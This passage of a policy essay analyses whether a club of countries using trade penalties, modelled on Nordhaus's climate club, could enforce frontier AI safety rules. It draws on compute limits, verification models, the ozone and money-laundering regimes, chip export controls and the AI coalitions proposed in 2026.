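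Banning outsiders' AI services, which MIRI also proposes, would be easier to sustain politically. It would protect members' firms from competitors that save money by neglecting safety, so some of those firms would want their governments to enforce the ban. Customers would lose access to the banned services, however, so a member country as a whole might not profit as it can from a small tariff.

### What would members agree to?

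Countries disagree about the right carbon price, but they can bargain over a single number. Nordhaus calculated which price each region would prefer if a tonne of carbon dioxide did $25 of damage worldwide. These prices ranged from $9 for South Africa to $40 for the Middle East, yet every region preferred a weak club to none.

AI safety has no such common unit. A government might require thorough testing but allow poor security, or protect its models well but release them too early. Negotiators would have to decide how much strictness in one area could make up for laxity in another.

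Limits on the computing power used for training are the closest equivalent to a carbon price. Ansari explains that governments like to regulate computing power because they can detect large training runs, restrict access to chips and count calculations. Such a limit would also place little burden on most countries, because they have no developers near it, so negotiators could concentrate on the few countries with developers who are.

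The number of calculations measures danger only indirectly. Developers can use more efficient algorithms, adapt an existing model (typically with less than 1% of the computing power used to train it), or improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer. If the computing power needed for a dangerous model halved every year, a limit just low enough to prevent one today would have to fall to an eighth of its current level within three years.

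A treaty can provide for such changes. Under MIRI's plan, a technical body could change the limits immediately for 30 days unless the treaty's council objected. Carbon prices would probably have to rise over time too, but members could agree on a schedule in advance. They couldn't do that for AI limits, because nobody can predict when discoveries will come. Each cut in the limit would also require members to give up more, giving governments a new reason to reconsider membership.

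### Could members check compliance?

A carbon tax is a published law, and collecting it leaves financial records. A government might secretly refund the tax, but a year of cheating by one country would hardly change the climate. Secret AI development might change the balance of power within a year, so an AI club would have to detect cheating while the other members still had time to respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem for two countries that agree to pause frontier AI. The follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work while the leader stayed paused. If the leader discovers this in time, it resumes too. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unattractive at the start. The pause is still not safe, because a follower that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of escaping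 timely detection.

The agreement becomes harder to maintain because both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause. After two years, a cheating follower could catch up in 5.74 months. The leader then has less time to respond, so the countries must spend more on monitoring to keep the same chance of detecting cheating. After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start.

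Gan assumed the payoffs, so these dates are illustrations rather than forecasts. His model also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which may be one reason arms control agreements are rare.

Gan's model has no trade penalty, but adding one shows how a club might help. In the model, cooperation is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and an open race 1. If a country caught cheating also suffered a trade penalty of 1, the chance of detection needed at the start would fall from 32% to 22%. With the other assumptions unchanged, the agreement would still be workable after two years. Trade penalties can therefore make up for some weakness in monitoring, but they are useless if members never detect cheating.

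Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware and found that the ones most useful for a treaty were the least developed. Cloud companies already keep billing records, and inspectors can measure a data centre's power consumption. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators trying to hide their work. A treaty would benefit more from chips that reliably count their own calculations, or from cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari cites an estimate that counting mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread enough. Meanwhile, chipmaking may spread to more countries, which would make it harder for a few of them to require the technology everywhere.

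Aarne and Petrie are more optimistic. They propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip to report on its use or enforce agreed rules, and believe a basic system could grow fairly quickly. Rival states would have to trust the design, so each bloc might supply its own processor and have the two check each other's results. An international body would also oversee factories and register chips. If someone tampered with 1,000 chips and inspectors thoroughly tested one in every thousand of all chips, they would have a 63% chance of testing at least one of the altered ones.

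Ansari argues that the hardware only has to leave evidence of tampering, as seals do in nuclear inspections, because a state could not easily alter thousands of chips one by one. A hidden flaw in the chips' design or production would be more dangerous because it could affect all of them at once.

### How strict could the rules be?

An AI club that tightened its rules without raising its penalties could fail as Nordhaus's club did at a high carbon price. Suppose again that a complete coalition can impose a penalty of 50. A duty to report large training runs might cost a state 2 and bring it a safety gain of 1. If the state gave up no racing advantage by reporting, a coalition with only 2% of the market could enforce the duty.

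A halt might instead cost 100 and give up a racing advantage of 40. Even the complete coalition's penalty would offset only 50 of that 140, so a state would join only if it valued its own safety gain at 90 or more. A government convinced that superintelligence would destroy its country might value it that highly, but it would then need assurance that its rivals were stopping too more than it needed a penalty.

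Rules on safety testing would fall between reporting and a halt. Whether a club could enforce them would depend heavily on how much they slowed development, since a country might lose little advantage in a short delay but could lose its lead in a long one.

Reporting rules are also easier to administer. According to Ansari, an American executive order of October 2023 showed that a government could require reports based on computing power, though the next administration revoked it in January 2025. The order did not show whether developers would report accurately if they had a reason to lie. Reporting alone would not stop a dangerous training run, but it could give members some of the information about chips and data centres they would need to enforce a stricter limit later.

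## What existing clubs and AI coalitions have done

Governments have formed many climate clubs, but none works like Nordhaus's, which would put tariffs on outsiders. *Climate club politics* (Unger 2026) reviewed 136 publications and found no existing club with such tariffs. Evidence about penalties therefore has to come from international regimes on the ozone layer and money laundering, and from American restrictions on AI chips.

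### Climate clubs without penalties

*Climate clubs: politically feasible and desirable?* (Falkner, Nasiritousi and Reischl, 2022) distinguishes three types of club. Members of a normative club declare a shared goal, and any country that endorses the goal can join. A bargaining club brings powerful countries together to negotiate, however ambitious or reluctant they are. A transformational club, such as Nordhaus's, has binding rules, benefits reserved for members, and penalties for countries that break the rules or stay out.

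Falkner and colleagues considered the transformational club the least feasible, because major powers tend to reject binding rules on complex issues that divide them. In their view, Nordhaus explains how his club would work once it existed but not how governments would agree to create it. They expected high carbon tariffs to provoke retaliation or legal challenges before they attracted large emitters. They based this forecast on international relations research, since nobody had tried such a club. Of the 24 diplomats, officials and academics they interviewed, 17 were unfamiliar with the idea.

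The best-known club with this name is the Climate Club, which the G7 and the German government initiated in 2022. It began with only the G7 countries, but Germany recruited developing countries to make it more representative, and it grew to 46 members. Its members cooperate on cutting industrial emissions. The club has no minimum carbon price and no tariff on outsiders, so its growth is weak evidence of whether countries would join a club that had both.

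Other clubs have also grown by requiring little of their members. According to research that Unger cites, most members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance had no coal power when they joined or had nearly finished phasing it out. Under the Global Methane Pledge, 160 countries agreed to a target of cutting methane emissions by 30% by 2030. Four years later, only a few had concrete plans, and even fewer could show verified cuts. Unger finds that clubs are better at sharing technical knowledge and drawing attention to neglected problems.

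The EU and the United States came closer to a penalty in their talks on steel and aluminium between 2021 and 2024. They discussed taxing imported steel whose production released more than a set amount of carbon. The United States wanted to exclude China, but Unger suggests that the EU may have hoped China would make cleaner steel to keep its access to both markets. Those aims conflict, since China would have little reason to change if it could never join. The two sides never reached an agreement.

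The EU's carbon border tax charges outsiders. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. The charge starts low and rises as the EU withdraws free emission permits from its own producers, a process due to finish in 2034. Unger classes the tax as domestic policy because the EU is not a climate club, though other scholars see it as the start of one.

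The tax resembles Nordhaus's club in one respect, because it gives other governments a reason to price carbon. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, so a foreign government that taxes carbon keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, which sells more to the EU than to anyone else, passed a law in July 2025 that provides for its own carbon market. The border tax gave it a reason to do so, but probably not the only one. It is too early to tell whether the tax will cut world emissions by more than the small amount that simulations predict.

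Unger also objects that small clubs can make rules for countries that had no part in writing them. If the EU and the United States had agreed on a definition of clean steel, exporters elsewhere would have had to meet it or lose two of the world's largest steel markets. Poorer countries may lack the money and expertise to comply. Only about a tenth of the publications she reviewed mention justice. Unfairness can also make a club less effective. Some of the people Falkner and colleagues interviewed feared that countries would respond by joining rival clubs.

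### Two regimes that penalised outsiders

To join the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries had to agree to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators. Members also agreed to penalize countries outside the treaty by ending trade in these chemicals with them, and later banned imports of their products that contained the chemicals. A country that had not joined could avoid these penalties by showing that it followed the same rules. Every country eventually joined.

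The trade bans probably helped, but in 1990 members also agreed to create a fund to pay for developing countries' switch to safer chemicals, and China and India joined only afterwards. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which kept the cost of compliance down. It is therefore unclear how many countries would have joined because of the bans alone.

The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. In 1993 they decided this was not feasible. The import ban proposed by Trager and colleagues would face the same difficulty with products designed using uncertified AI.

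The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It puts countries with weak controls on a public "grey list" while they carry out an agreed plan, and the most serious cases on a "black list". Between 2000 and 2006, under an earlier procedure, it listed 23 countries and territories and removed all of them after they made reforms.

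Much of the penalty comes from private companies. Banks check transactions with listed countries more closely or stop doing business there. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduced foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of a country's GDP. Banks act largely to protect themselves, so the governments behind FATF do not each have to decide whether punishing a country is worth the lost trade. An AI club would need companies with a similar reason to avoid countries with weak rules.

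FATF has had less influence over governments that are isolated or very powerful. Iran and North Korea have been on the black list for many years. In 2023 FATF suspended Russia's membership but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to. The reforms that get a country off a list are easier to observe than a fall in money laundering, so the number of countries removed may overstate how much crime FATF has prevented.

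### Chip controls and retaliation

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. It has relaxed these restrictions for reasons other than AI safety. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. In July it reversed the decision, and the Commerce Secretary linked the change to a deal on Chinese rare-earth magnets. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

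China's control of important minerals gives it a way to retaliate. It began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium in 2023, banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, and suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The 2015 climate club simulations assumed that a treaty would prohibit such retaliation. China's retaliation appears to have won concessions, which weakens the threat of further controls on China.

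When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November 2026, the leaders were friendly in public but still had not settled their differences over chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The United States had put new restrictions on AI chips shortly before the meeting (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of the mineral ban was due to expire later that month (China Money Network, *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties*, 2026).

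The controls may still have slowed Chinese AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that they are a major reason for the American lead. But Anthropic has said that China stays close behind by evading the controls and by distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in tighter controls as well as a view about safety.

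Chinese models also weaken a club's power to exclude. Many are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's continuing permission. If a club cut a country off from American models, that country could use Chinese ones instead. Some American companies also use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, has used Alibaba's Qwen models in its customer service. If the club banned Chinese models at home, it would also hurt its own companies that use them.

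### When members lose access too

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off all foreign citizens, even those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (The National, 2026). According to Anthropic, officials worried that the wrong people might compromise the models and get hold of them. The models became available again on July 1.

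The government showed that it could cut off foreign users quickly. But the restriction was based on citizenship, so British and Japanese users lost access no matter how carefully their governments regulated AI. A club's main benefit is worth less to members if its most powerful member can withdraw it without warning. European governments and Canada were already trying to depend less on American technology, and the episode added to their concern, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026).

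### Four coalitions for AI

Governments and AI companies proposed or expanded several coalitions in 2026. They differ in whom they would admit and in what outsiders would lose.

| Coalition | Who can join | Cost of staying out | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's coalition | Democracies first, then countries that meet its standards | Adversaries get no advanced chips or chipmaking machines | Proposal |
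| US-led coalition discussed at the G7 | American partners, but not China | Possible loss of access to chips and frontier models | Proposal |
| Pax Silica | Partners in AI supply chains that the United States trusts | No automatic penalty | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Any sovereign state | None | Still being planned in June 2026 |

Amodei relies on incentives similar to those in Nordhaus's club, although he does not cite Nordhaus. He wants democracies to keep increasing the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of exclusion. Members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and coordinate rules for testing dangerous models. Countries with different political systems could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join.

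His entry condition reflects both safety and rivalry. Members would have to reject the use of AI for repression as well as regulate dangerous models, and the coalition would help democracies outcompete governments that refused. To join, China would therefore have to accept limits on domestic surveillance as well as safety rules. Limiting surveillance may be a worthwhile aim, but requiring it makes the same penalty less likely to secure China's agreement on safety.

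Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a Toda Peace Institute article, that such a coalition would lack both verification and legitimacy. Its members could inspect one another but not the rival whose projects might worry them most. Countries outside it, including poor ones with weak defences against cyberattacks and disease, would face the dangers without having helped write the rules. He prefers a process under the United Nations and points out that the main nuclear treaty was designed for rivals as well as friends.

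Ryan's argument about verification is stronger than his alternative, a broader organisation. Such an organisation might win more consent, but it would still need a way to deter free-riding, and Ryan proposes no penalty for countries that refuse to take part. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Ryan notes that the United States abandoned talks on inspections for biological weapons in 2001.

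The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took similar ideas to a private lunch at the G7 summit in June 2026. PYMNTS, relaying a CNBC report based on an unnamed source, said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for cooperation on access to frontier models and trade in chips that would exclude China. In his published remarks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a broader request for an international forum to set "globally accepted standards for testing". Both accounts mentioned safety, but only CNBC's described limiting membership because of rivalry with China.

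Pax Silica has gone furthest towards an actual coalition. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to compete with China in AI supply chains (Atlantic Council, *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, called it an "economic security coalition" in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. The European Commission signed the group's founding declaration for the EU in June 2026. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports criticism that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, though he considers it promising.

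On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed another agreement, the San Francisco Declaration. They promised to protect sensitive technologies and infrastructure and planned five working groups, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which drew on a State Department release. The reported terms concern theft, hostile control and dependence on unreliable suppliers rather than the safety of AI models. Radar Digital (2026) reported that the declaration brought no immediate trade restrictions.

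Pax Silica does not apply Amodei's political test either, since its signatories include Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are not democracies. Useful suppliers and investors can join if they side with the United States on technology. China's state-run Science and Technology Daily (2026) called the group an "exclusive small circle" that politicises the supply chain. This criticism is predictable from the excluded rival, but it fits the coalition's stated purpose.

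China has proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, as an alternative. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) compares its design with 14 other international bodies and agreements on AI. The paper found that it would combine three features not found together in any established global body: membership for any sovereign state, no test of political values, and a focus on economic development. It scored one out of five for its institutional machinery because it had no charter, budget or voting rules. The comparison relies partly on China's description of its plans, so it shows what China is offering rather than how the organisation would behave.

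The organisation would not exclude anyone, but it could still compete with an American-led club. If it gave poor countries access to AI without strict safety rules, they would lose less by staying out of the club. China could make the club's conditions seem not worth accepting without matching all of its benefits.

### What can middle powers do?

Most countries have no frontier developer of their own but might influence developers by setting conditions for selling AI in their markets. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules in 19 countries and the EU. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were legally binding, and only the EU legally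 required model developers to test their models.

Schwab and colleagues describe Anton Leicht's argument that middle powers should stop trying to constrain frontier developers. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI law, and Leicht doubts that any agreement could bind a US government determined to control its own AI industry. He thinks middle powers should focus instead on how people use AI within their borders.

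The disagreement depends partly on what a developer must change to enter a market. If a country only asks for extra documents, the developer can supply them there and sell the same model everywhere. But when a large market requires changes to the model itself, keeping separate versions may cost more than adopting the stricter standard worldwide. Some scholars think the EU's code of practice for AI models already works this way, because its safety measures apply to the model. The developer could still withdraw, so the rule is effective only if the market is large enough to be worth staying in.

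Schwab and colleagues believe that countries can fill many gaps in their own laws without waiting for an international agreement. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after a crisis. These views are compatible, because middle powers could now prepare the laws and testing bodies that a larger coalition would need later. But most of the countries studied do not yet have a binding standard that a club could use as its entry condition.

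### Talks between the rivals

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI safety directly. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for these talks (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After their November meeting, China said both sides had promised to cooperate more on AI, despite the dispute over chips. Neither country had to join a club first, but there is no known penalty for breaking the promises.

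Amodei also called in September for slowing frontier development, and eventually for agreements that include China. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research. If those signs appeared before safeguards were ready, both countries would slow or pause specified work. Wagman, who once chaired FATF's group on risk, argues that the agreement would not require trust if cheating were easy enough to detect and the consequences serious enough to deter it. Safety would be the only condition for entry, but the two governments have not accepted it.

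No coalition has yet penalised a country for failing to make frontier AI safe. The ozone and money-laundering regimes are only two cases, and neither required a great power to give up a military advantage. Chip controls affect such an advantage, but China could not have regained access to chips by adopting safety rules, so its response cannot show whether it would accept that trade.
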